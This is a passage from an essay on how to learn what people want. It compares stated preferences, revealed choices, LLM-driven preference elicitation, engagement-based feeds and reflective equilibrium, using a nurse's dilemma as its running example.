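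On a third view, which psychologists call *preference construction*, people had no preference about the case until they answered. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which concerns the people whose judgements developers use to train language models, describes this as a kind of sampling. A person draws on whichever considerations come to mind at the time, and a different sample leads to a different answer. Unlike the noise explanation, this view predicts that a researcher could push answers in a chosen direction by changing what people think about first, as Ariely and colleagues did with prices.

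Constructed preferences can still have some value. According to the same paper, if someone chooses one option in 75% of contexts because they weigh legitimate considerations differently from one context to another, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference.

Interviews about kidney allocation show how hard it is to tell whether people are constructing a preference as they talk or already had it. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), one participant said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then began using it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. This person may have formed a new preference while talking, or may have cared about quality of life all along and only then noticed that work was relevant to it.

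Finally, a person may be unable to rank the options. This differs from indifference, which Boerstler and colleagues suggest as another reason for changed answers. Someone who thinks two patients have exactly equal claims can pick either, but a small added benefit to one should settle the choice. If Patient A would now gain an extra year of life and the person choosing is still just as torn, she probably did not think the claims were equal. The nurse might be in this position. An extra £500 a year would improve the job, but it might not help her decide.

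Noise complicates this test, because a small improvement would also have little effect on someone whose choices are noisy. Researchers would need to let people say they cannot decide, then check whether they still say so after more thought. The kidney studies made people choose every time, so anyone who could not rank the patients would have looked inconsistent.

Noise, construction and an inability to rank options would all make close cases less stable, so the link with difficulty does not settle which explanation is right. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices to understand why they changed their answers. Researchers could learn more by showing people their conflicting answers and asking which, if either, they stand by. Someone who had made a mistake should pick one answer and keep to it, while someone who had changed her mind should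 pick the later one and be able to say what changed it. Someone who had constructed both answers might defend whichever she was shown first. Construction is well supported for prices and bets, but without such a study it is only plausible for decisions about kidneys.

### Questions from a language model

Unlike a fixed questionnaire, a language model can ask the nurse what she meant and choose its next question based on her last answer. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) presented an early version of this method in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They instructed GPT-4, then a leading language model, to question people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, the model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions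 or made up examples for people to judge. For instance, it asked one person whether stealing bread is ethical if you can afford it but the shop is closed.

GPT-4 predicted how each person would judge new cases, after either asking them questions or reading a paragraph they had written about their preferences. Its predictions were better after asking questions in six of ten comparisons, although the advantage on the moral questions was not statistically significant. The paragraphs were sometimes wrong. For example, one person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

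Newer systems choose their questions more systematically. *VISTA* (2026) describes a program that infers someone's values from a few survey answers:

1. It starts with a range of possible value profiles for the person, some more probable than others.
2. For each question it could ask, it estimates how much the answer would improve its predictions of the person's other answers.
3. It asks the most informative question and updates the probabilities.
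4. It stops when even the best remaining question would add less than a set fraction of what the best question promised at the start.

Asking the nurse whether she cares about her father would be useless, because she would say yes under any plausible profile of her values. The program would learn much more by asking whether she would take the job if a sister moved back to look after him. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) similarly finds that language models ask better questions if they first reason explicitly about the possible answers.

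Boerstler and colleagues point out that close cases reveal the most about how a person makes decisions but also produce the least stable answers. A program can allow for this instability, but it has little evidence of it if it asks each question only once.

Another approach is to let people correct the program's conclusions about them. A single choice rarely shows which of the many differences between two options mattered, so in *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a program show people its conclusions after each choice, such as that they like actions that protect privacy. People could remove a conclusion or move it along a scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The program then looked for weights that fitted the person's choices and stayed close to these corrections. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the corrections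 made the program's predictions of other choices more accurate. Participants also preferred the profiles this method produced.

Explanations in people's own words did not help predict their choices in a study of heart transplants, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026). Thirteen participants explained their choices. A simple weighted sum of the patients' details predicted 82.3% of these participants' answers to further questions, while language models that could use the explanations predicted at most 79.2%. Thirteen people are too few to show that the simple method is better. Both figures may also be close to the highest accuracy possible, because even a perfect model of someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time would be right only 86% of the time.

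*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) reports that a chatbot's follow-up questions made survey answers more specific and detailed, though not on every measure or in every group. More detailed answers are not necessarily more valid. In the choice blindness experiments, false answers had the greatest lasting effect on the people who had explained them at length.

### Whether the questions steer the answers

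To check whether GPT-4's questions had changed what people thought, Li and colleagues compared people it had questioned with people who had only written about their preferences. Similar proportions of each group answered yes to each test question. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison would have missed shifts in opposite directions that cancelled out. The groups were also small, with 20 to 30 people for each method and subject, and the conversations lasted only five minutes.

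The evidence is clearer that the way a researcher asks can change a stated preference. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short stretches of play in a driving game scored by points. One stretch might have earned more points so far, while the other showed better decisions. Training people to use one of these standards, or showing them the relevant scores, brought their answers close to that standard. Changing only the wording of the question also had an effect, but not in every setting. The scoring rules stayed the same throughout, so people's stated preferences could change even when the goal of the game did not.

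An AI adviser also decides which subjects to raise. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) used simulations to study how language models' preferences for some kinds of information affect the series of questions they ask. The simulations did not include real conversations, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) tested an interviewer that was instructed to be neutral, using research assistants who posed as unusual respondents. Precautions like these can prevent leading questions, but an interviewer could still spend the whole conversation on one subject, such as the nurse's father, even if every question were worded neutrally.

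A program's predictions about a person can improve because it has steered her choices. If it tells her that she values privacy, and she then makes her later choices fit that description, its predictions will improve even if the description was initially wrong. A better test would randomly assign people to different AI interviewers, or to the same questions in a different order, then have them all judge the same new cases that day and again some weeks later. If their judgements differed depending on which AI interviewed them, their value profiles would partly reflect the interviewer.

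## What behaviour reveals

If the nurse's answers depend on who asks her and how, the assistant could ignore them and look at what she does. Many economists prefer this kind of evidence, because you can say you would give up your Sundays for your father without ever having to do it.

### Preferences as patterns of choice

The economist Paul Samuelson laid the foundations of revealed preference theory in 1938. If someone takes tea when she could have had coffee, she reveals a preference for tea. On the strict version of the theory, preferences are just patterns in what people choose, so an economist does not need to know what anyone is thinking. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) argues against this version.

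The choices do have to be consistent. Suppose a canteen offers tea, coffee and juice, and a customer takes tea. The next day the juice has run out, and she takes coffee. Tea and coffee were available on both days, so she has revealed a preference for tea over coffee and for coffee over tea, and no ranking of the drinks fits both choices. She has broken what economists call the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, under which someone who picks tea when coffee is available must never pick coffee when tea is available.

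A customer who is offered only two drinks at a time could satisfy the weak axiom and still choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger condition that rules out cycles of this kind, whatever their length. If a customer's choices meet it, an economist can rank the drinks in an order that fits all her choices.

Amartya Sen objected that a choice can express many things besides a preference for the chosen option. In one of his examples, a guest who would like an apple politely leaves it when it is the last one in the bowl, but takes one when there are two. He has broken the weak axiom of revealed preference, because he chose nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing. Yet his preferences are the same in both cases, since he likes apples and dislikes looking greedy.

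Sen also argued that people sometimes follow a rule even when they would be better off breaking it. The nurse may visit her father every Sunday because she enjoys it, because she promised, or because that is what daughters in her family do. Choices can also result from false beliefs, as Daniel Hausman and other critics have stressed. If she turned the job down because she wrongly thought the hospital needed her at once, her choice would not show that she prefers to stay.

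*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) replies that objections about belief establish less than the critics think. Economists must consider people's beliefs when describing the options, but they can still treat the preference itself as a pattern in behaviour. On this approach, the nurse turned down a job she believed would start at once. Economists can describe the guest's options in a similar way, as taking the last apple or leaving it, which is a different choice from taking one apple of two.

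That seems a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help much with a log of someone's behaviour, which would show that the nurse declined the job but not what she thought she was declining. An economist also needs to limit how finely the options are described. Otherwise "coffee on a day without juice" and "coffee on a day with juice" are different options, so the canteen customer was consistent after all, and no choice could ever count as inconsistent.

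Critics also complain that if a preference is only a pattern in choices, it cannot explain a choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that economists can explain choices by showing that many of them fit one pattern, without finding their causes. This might satisfy someone studying how thousands of households respond to the price of bread. But the nurse is looking for a cause, because she wants to know why she can't answer one letter.

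### One choice, three explanations

Even if the assistant knew what the nurse would do in every possible situation, it could not work out what she wants from her behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides an explanation of someone's behaviour into two parts. The *reward function* scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants to take it. The *planner* turns those scores into actions, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, which many different pairs of reward function and planner could produce.

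Suppose that the nurse spends every Sunday with her father when she could be viewing flats in the new city. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Score for visiting him | Score for viewing flats | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score |
| She reliably picks what she least wants | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score |
| She has no preferences | 0 | 0 | Follows her Sunday habit |

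The same trick works for everything she does. If whatever she would do in each situation scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a planner that picks the highest score will reproduce all her behaviour. So will a planner that picks the lowest score if every 1 becomes −1, or one that is just a list of her habits if every score is zero. These explanations predict the same behaviour every Sunday, so watching her for longer would not show which is right. But an assistant that treated her as rational would help her get to her father's house, and one that assumed she always did what she least wanted would try to keep her away.

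Any reward function fits her behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the assistant did for her, some set of wants would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The same difficulty arises with explanations more realistic than the idea that the nurse always does what she least wants. She may want the job and give in to guilt every Sunday, or she may want to be near her father and look up rents as a kind of daydream. Both explanations fit what she does, but they differ on which part of it is the mistake.

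A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the explanation, and argue that this does not help:

- Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate everything the nurse does, so its program can't be much shorter than a program that just describes her behaviour.
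- Each explanation in the table, extended to the rest of her life, is a description of her behaviour plus a few short instructions. It is therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
- Anyone who had the true explanation could put a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner. The result would be almost exactly as simple, and it would imply that she wants the opposite of what she really wants.

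They also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the silly ones. It would have to include the strength of every bias, such as how far an arbitrary number shifts the price she would pay for something, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is very short.

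Assumptions about what people are likely to want, or what counts as a mistake, do help. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. The kidney studies assumed that a person is more likely to choose the patient with the higher score, which rules out someone who reliably picks the lower one. But their formula treats mistakes as random, so if a smoker gives in at ten o'clock every night, a program using it will conclude that he wants to smoke then. Owain Evans and colleagues made a more specific assumption, that people may plan badly or give too much weight to the present, and wrote programs that estimate these tendencies together with the person's preferences.

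Looking inside the person might also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and matches his bet when she could fold. Her cards are very strong, but Bob has been playing as if his are stronger. She may want to win money and think the odds favour her. Or she may want the exact opposite, to seduce Bob by letting him win, and expect him to win because he seems confident. An observer who could see that she was calculating from the cards and ignoring Bob's manner could tell that she wanted the money. But the observer would still have to know which of her internal states were about the cards, which is a hard problem with a human brain.

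Asking Alice or the nurse would not avoid the result, because what people say is also behaviour. An assistant that treats "I want to stay" as evidence relies on the assumption that people usually say what they want. This is reasonable, and people constantly make similar assumptions about each other and often agree. The result is therefore no reason to stop inferring wants from behaviour, but it does mean that someone has to decide what counts as a mistake before the nurse's behaviour can show what she wants. With an AI adviser, this is likely to be the developer.

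### Two selves at one screen

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what can happen when a company assumes that its users make no mistakes. It compares a user to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who responds by refilling the bowl may be making things worse, although refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine.

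In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next post automatically. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it allows for what the impulsive self will do once the app is open. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- *v* is the average benefit of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
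- *W* is what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.

On average, the reflective self stays interested for 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) posts and gains *v* − *W* from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) posts, each of which costs her *W*. This gives:

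Posts viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Net benefit = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Suppose that *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, and that the company gradually makes its posts more moreish:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (she stops opening the app) |

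The company can see how many posts people view but not how much they benefit. The number of views rises steadily until the user suddenly quits, and it is highest when she gains nothing. If the company had instead made its posts interesting for longer, with *q* at 0.9 and no moreishness, she would also have viewed ten posts, but with a net benefit of 10. Her average session length does not distinguish the two cases.

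The company in this model is trying to make its users happy, so the harm does not depend on greed. Moreishness is also not always bad. If the more moreish posts are also more valuable, the user's benefit can rise with her viewing at first and then fall.

In the model, opening the app is also better evidence of benefit than staying on it, because the reflective self always decides whether to open it but only sometimes decides when to leave. But people often open apps out of habit, which would make even this evidence weaker than it is in the model.

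### What users say about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a real feed gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. Twitter ranked tweets by how likely each person was to reply, share, linger and so on. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in this ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read them all in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

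People liked the tweets in the ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the answers normally vary). But they liked the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked feed's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and the ranked feed made people feel worse about the other political side.

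Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. For political tweets, then, people's behaviour conflicted with their stated preferences. For tweets in general the two roughly agreed, so the study does not show that engagement is useless as a guide to what people want.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked about twenty tweets for each participant by that person's own answers. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other. Participants may sincerely have wanted this, even if some would also say people should listen to their opponents. Twitter had chosen about half of the tweets for engagement, so a feed drawn from a larger pool might have included more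 civil tweets from the other side.

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared feeds with people's values rather than with their opinions of particular posts. In autumn 2024, 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) described their own values, such as caring, tradition and concern for nature, and the researchers compared these with the values a language model identified in posts. The values in posts from accounts people followed tended to match their own, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values X's algorithm favoured when it chose among these posts were negatively correlated with the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

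How well engagement reflects people's values seems to depend on the kind of engagement. The posts that people liked and reposted tended to match their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, with average correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Sen's objection applies here, since a reply may express interest or outrage. Replies made up under 7% of the engagement in the study, but according to material that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats argue with posts they dislike and so get more of them. If so, the feed would be altering the behaviour it learns from. They have not tested this directly, and their data on personal engagement came from only 149 people.

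For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants blamed the feed's ranking, which they thought put engagement ahead of quality. When they built a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed for engagement.

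Kim and colleagues left out people who showed no such gap, so the study can't show how common it is. They used an imaginary person to reduce the temptation to give answers that sounded good. But people might choose worthier things for others than they would enjoy themselves.

Feeds may be able to respect what people say they want without becoming less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The feed reduced users' exposure to toxic content without spoiling their enjoyment of the platform. Companies already combine what users say with how they behave. According to Milli and colleagues, experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms use survey answers in their rankings, and that doing so can make users more likely to come back.

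### When words and choices conflict

When what someone says conflicts with what she does, one option is to trust the choice. This makes most sense when she had to give something up, knew what she was choosing, and had a reason to give a flattering answer. A man who says he loves opera but hasn't been for ten years, although he could easily have gone, probably doesn't love it much. But a choice with real stakes doesn't always reflect a settled preference. Thinking of their social security numbers affected how much students offered for keyboards and chocolates, even though they knew they might have to pay.

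Trusting what a person says she wants over what she chose makes more sense when she chose quickly or out of habit, or when a company designed the options to be hard to resist. Someone who says in a survey that she wants fewer angry posts on social media has at least stopped to consider the question. But her answer may still describe an ideal she has never tried living with.

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that relies on choices but discards some of them:

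1. Record each choice together with its circumstances, such as the time of day or the order of the options.
2. Discard choices made in suspect circumstances, where there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood the options or that something else went wrong in the way she chose.
3. Rank one option above another only if, in the choices that remain, she sometimes picks it and never picks the other when both are available.

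If the remaining choices conflict, the rule leaves the options unranked. It would not rank the two bets for the student who always chose one but put a higher price on the other, unless there was evidence against either choosing or pricing as a method. This is more cautious than picking one method and calling its result his true preference.

The ranking depends on which choices count as suspect. Suppose a woman keeps scrolling on her phone in bed, but every morning she sets a limit so that she will sleep. If every choice counts, the rule doesn't rank scrolling against sleep. If her choices in bed are suspect, she prefers sleep. Someone could also argue that her morning choices are suspect, because by then she forgets how much she enjoys the evening, and in that case she prefers scrolling.

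In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to a habit among economists of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this assumes each person has a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that there is no good reason to think of people this way.

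Suppose a canteen customer chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever is at the front. Correcting her reasoning would not show which she really prefers, because she hasn't misread a label or made an error of reasoning. She may have had no preference until she saw the counter.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule can handle this customer by leaving cake and fruit unranked. It can also discard a choice she made after misreading a label. That doesn't require assuming a hidden self, since she would call the choice a mistake herself. The objection has more force if someone discards every choice of cake she made when hungry, on the grounds that her preferences when less hungry are her actual ones. Kleinberg and colleagues openly make the same kind of assumption by treating the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones.

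*The econ within or the econ above* defends the idea that preferences can be corrected without assuming an inner agent. It separates procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. The corrected preferences could then be the ones she would have if her attitudes were coherent, even if they don't already exist inside her. But this standard may not produce a single answer, because the canteen customer would be equally coherent whether she always took cake or always took fruit.

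The nurse's behaviour is divided in the same way. She gives her Sundays to her father and has looked up rents eleven times, so an assistant that trusted her choices over her words would still have to decide which choices to trust. If most of the searches came after bad shifts, the assistant might discard them as the product of a bad mood. But she might also see her present job most clearly then, and her search record would not show which explanation was right.

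## Reflective equilibrium

The nurse's words and behaviour each give conflicting evidence, and more of either may not help. She could instead try to work out a view of her obligations that she is willing to stand by. Many philosophers would recommend *reflective equilibrium*, a method in which a person compares her judgements about cases with her general principles and revises each in light of the other until they agree.

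### From Goodman to Daniels

Nelson Goodman proposed the method in the 1950s to explain what justifies rules of inference (Beisbart and Brun, 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). On his account, people amend a rule if it leads to inferences they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls gave the method its name and brought it into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

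Rawls started from what he called *considered judgements*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person making one should be reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The nurse has a stake in her own move but not in a stranger's, so she has good reason to consider other people's cases as well as her own.

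Rawls also set aside judgements that people make hesitantly. Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence is no reason to dismiss a judgement before reflection has begun. For example, someone with far-right views may be weakly inclined towards equality, and discarding that inclination at the start would remove something that might have changed their mind.

In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that fit her initial judgements and makes only minor changes to them, ending up with a tidier version of what she already thought. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, which Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and she may change her mind completely. Norman Daniels described the wide version in 1979 as a fit between considered judgements, principles, and background theories, such as those about psychology and society.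 Rawls doubted that anyone could complete it, because it would mean considering every plausible principle and every relevant argument.

Daniels added that background theories need some support of their own. Suppose the nurse thinks people should stay near their parents because those who leave always regret it. If she believes this only because leaving seems wrong to her, it adds nothing to her case. The finding that people overestimate how long they will feel bad has support of its own, because it comes from research unrelated to her dilemma.

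As a procedure, the method goes roughly like this:

1. Collect judgements that you hold with some confidence, including judgements about other people's choices.
2. Propose a principle that would explain several of them.
3. Look for judgements that conflict with the principle.
4. Revise the principle or the judgement. Neither automatically takes priority.
5. Check the result against background theories, and revise again if necessary.
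6. Repeat until another round changes nothing.

The result is still provisional, since a new case or argument can start the process again.

### Two ways out for the nurse

The nurse believes that family comes first, by which she means that people should live near a parent who is ill. But her sister emigrated when their father was ill, and the nurse told her she was right to go.

Thinking about other cases, the nurse finds two more judgements she is fairly sure of. One is that she would be wrong to move away from her father now. The other is that a colleague, an only child, did nothing wrong when he hired good carers for his sick mother and took a job abroad.

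Her sister and the colleague are both in the wrong under her principle. She could accept this, but she would be giving up two judgements to keep one principle. She could give up less by changing the principle in one of at least two ways.

The nurse might decide that an ill parent should have one child living nearby. By that principle, her sister was free to leave because the nurse was still there, but the nurse should stay because nobody else is there now. She would also have to change her mind about her colleague, who left his mother with no child nearby.

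Or she might decide that children must make sure an ill parent has good care, but need not provide it themselves. On this view, her sister did nothing wrong, because their father was well looked after, and neither did the colleague. The nurse can take the job once she has arranged good care, but she has to give up her judgement that leaving would be wrong.

| | One child nearby | Good care from anyone |
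|---|---|---|
| Her sister was right to emigrate | Keeps | Keeps |
| She would be wrong to leave her father | Keeps | Gives up |
| Her colleague did nothing wrong | Gives up | Keeps |
| What she should do | Stay | Go, after arranging care |

Both sets of values are coherent, and both keep part of what she meant by putting family first. Each requires her to give up one judgement, and they lead to opposite choices.

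Background theories might help her choose between the two positions. If her father has an illness that makes unfamiliar people frightening, good care from a stranger may be impossible, and she should then stay under the second principle too. Or she may realise that she would never have expected a brother to turn the job down, and suspect that her judgement about herself comes from how her family treats daughters. But she could consider all this and still find both positions defensible.

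### Scoring an equilibrium

Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too vague to assess. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, answer with a model that a computer can run. It represents a person by her *commitments*, which are the sentences she accepts, and her *theory*, which is a set of principles. A fixed list of arguments determines which sentences follow from which. The program scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures, with 1 as the best possible score:

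- *Account* is how closely the theory's consequences match her commitments. It falls if the theory contradicts a commitment or fails to imply it, and falls less if the theory implies something she has not accepted.
- *Systematicity* is higher when fewer principles have more consequences.
- *Faithfulness* is how well she has kept to her initial commitments. Adding new ones costs nothing.

The total is a weighted sum. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues use these weights:

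Total = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

The program begins with the initial commitments and finds the theory that gives the highest total. It then holds that theory fixed and finds the commitments that give the highest total. It alternates between these two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. If two options tie, it picks one at random.

The nurse's problem has only five sentences, her three judgements and the two new principles, so it is small enough to work out by hand. If she adopts either principle with all its consequences, her theory is a single principle that matches her commitments exactly, so account and systematicity are both 1. Either way, she reverses one of her initial judgements. The penalty is the square of that judgement's share of the five sentences, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/5)² = 0.96, and the weighted total is 0.35 + 0.55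 + 0.096 = 0.996.

The two principles get the same score and are also tied when the program first looks for a theory, so it would decide at random whether she should take the job.

She could also keep all three judgements and treat each as a principle. Account and faithfulness would then be 1, but the three principles would together have only five consequences (the judgements themselves and the rejection of both new principles). Systematicity would be 1 − (2/5)² = 0.84, so the total would be only 0.912.

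This ranking depends on the weights. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.05 for systematicity and 0.40 for faithfulness, keeping the three separate judgements would score 0.992 and adopting either new principle would score 0.984. Reflective equilibrium is commonly charged with being too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues point out that whether this holds in their model also depends on the weight given to faithfulness. They leave open who should set the weights.

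A person's values may not need to be systematic. A scientist has good reason to want a few laws that explain a great deal, but the nurse may feel that what she owes her father has little to do with what her colleague owed his mother. Some philosophers reject moral principles altogether. A definition in the index of Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism* requires only that a person's judgements agree with each other. A person could still use the method by comparing cases and correcting inconsistencies, without looking for a rule that covers them all.

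The model also treats every commitment as equally firm. If the nurse is much surer about her father than about her colleague, that difference should break the tie. Beisbart and colleagues say such differences would be easy to add.

### Whether the end point is unique

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the total never falls from one step to the next and that the process always stops. It can stop below the highest possible total because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. In 500 runs from random starting points, it reached the highest total 95% of the time. Three-quarters of those results were *full* equilibria, in which the theory implied all the person's commitments and nothing else. When the researchers varied the weights at random, these figures were 88% and 65%.

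None of this guarantees a single answer. Three of the four examples that Beisbart and colleagues work through have one best end point. In the fourth, as in the nurse's case, two incompatible principles explain the initial commitments equally well, and the program can end with either. In later simulations of the same model, about three-quarters of the starting points that led to any full equilibrium led to just one. But two random starting points that each led to a single full equilibrium led to the same one only about a quarter of the time.

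*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) tested the original model and three variants on larger problems. The results depended so heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences that Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about how well the models perform. Full equilibria were fairly uncommon overall, although the models were good at removing inconsistencies.

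In the two variants that penalise each departure equally, Freivogel and Cacean found that if faithfulness has more weight than account, the best end point never drops an initial commitment. If account has more weight, the theory and the commitments always end up matching exactly. A slight change in the weights can therefore determine whether a person has to give up any of her initial commitments.

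### Coherent prejudice

A person can bring her prejudices into agreement with each other. Richard Brandt complained in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that a moral belief is more credible when someone holds it more strongly. If the beliefs a person starts with have no credibility, making them fit together may just produce a consistent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgement is that killing at random is morally required. Rawls's conditions for considered judgements concern how a person makes them, so they do not exclude this one. Kelly and McGrath would allow only justified judgements into the process.

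Defenders reply that people disagree about which judgements are justified, so that question should be settled within the process of reflective equilibrium, where everyone can examine the arguments. They compare the believer in random killing to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, whose bad results do not discredit the scientific method. Baumberger and Brun also argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position.

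These replies work well when a person has other beliefs that conflict with the prejudice. If the nurse thinks daughters should stay and sons may leave, she probably also thinks that a parent's needs don't depend on the child's sex, and she can notice the conflict. The replies work less well for someone whose upbringing has shaped all her judgements about families in the same way. She would have to rely on background theories, and her upbringing may also have shaped which theories she finds believable.

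How much this matters depends on what the nurse is asking. If she wants to know what she values now, a coherent prejudice may be an accurate answer. It is a much worse answer if she wants to know what she ought to value, or what she would want if she were better informed.

### More than one equilibrium

Rawls accepted that one person might be able to reach several equilibria, and that the course of her reflection might affect which one she reached. Critics say that a method that allows this cannot tell anyone what to believe. The difficulty is greater for groups. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model in which every individual was guaranteed to reach equilibrium, and still found it surprisingly hard for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

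A common reply is that people can compare equilibria as scientists compare theories, by asking which is simpler or explains more. This doesn't help the nurse, because her two principles are equally simple and explain equally many of her judgements.

T. M. Scanlon's advice about disagreements between people is more useful. He suggested going back to where the two sides diverged and asking whether either made a mistake there. If neither did, both conclusions may be justified. The nurse's two positions diverge over whether her father needs one of his children nearby or just needs good care. That question is much easier to answer than what she really wants. She could ask him, or consider how he got on with a paid carer the last time she was away.

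She may still be unable to decide after seeking reflective equilibrium, and would then have to choose anyway, much as Sartre said the young man had to. But she would at least know what each choice commits her to, including what she would have to think of her colleague.

### The order of the cases

The nurse might also reach a different equilibrium if she considered the cases in a different order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that order affected the moral judgements of professional philosophers about as much as those of other people. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed.

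In a follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. All read about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people unless someone acts. In *Switch*, a person diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In *Push*, a person shoves a hiker into its path. In *Drop*, a person pulls a lever that drops someone into its path through a trapdoor. Everyone judged *Switch* and one of the other two, rating each on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad.

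People generally rated Push worse than Switch, but those who read Push first tended to give Switch a similar rating. Of that group, 45% rated the two cases exactly the same, compared with 24% of those who read Switch first. When Drop replaced Push, the figures were 70% for those who read Drop first and 46% for those who read Switch first.

Expertise did not reduce the order effect. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 56% rated their two cases the same when Switch came second, compared with 26% when it came first. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about these problems were no less affected than the others.

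The researchers also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This group took about twice as long as the others, typically 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49, but the order of the cases affected them just as much as it affected the others.

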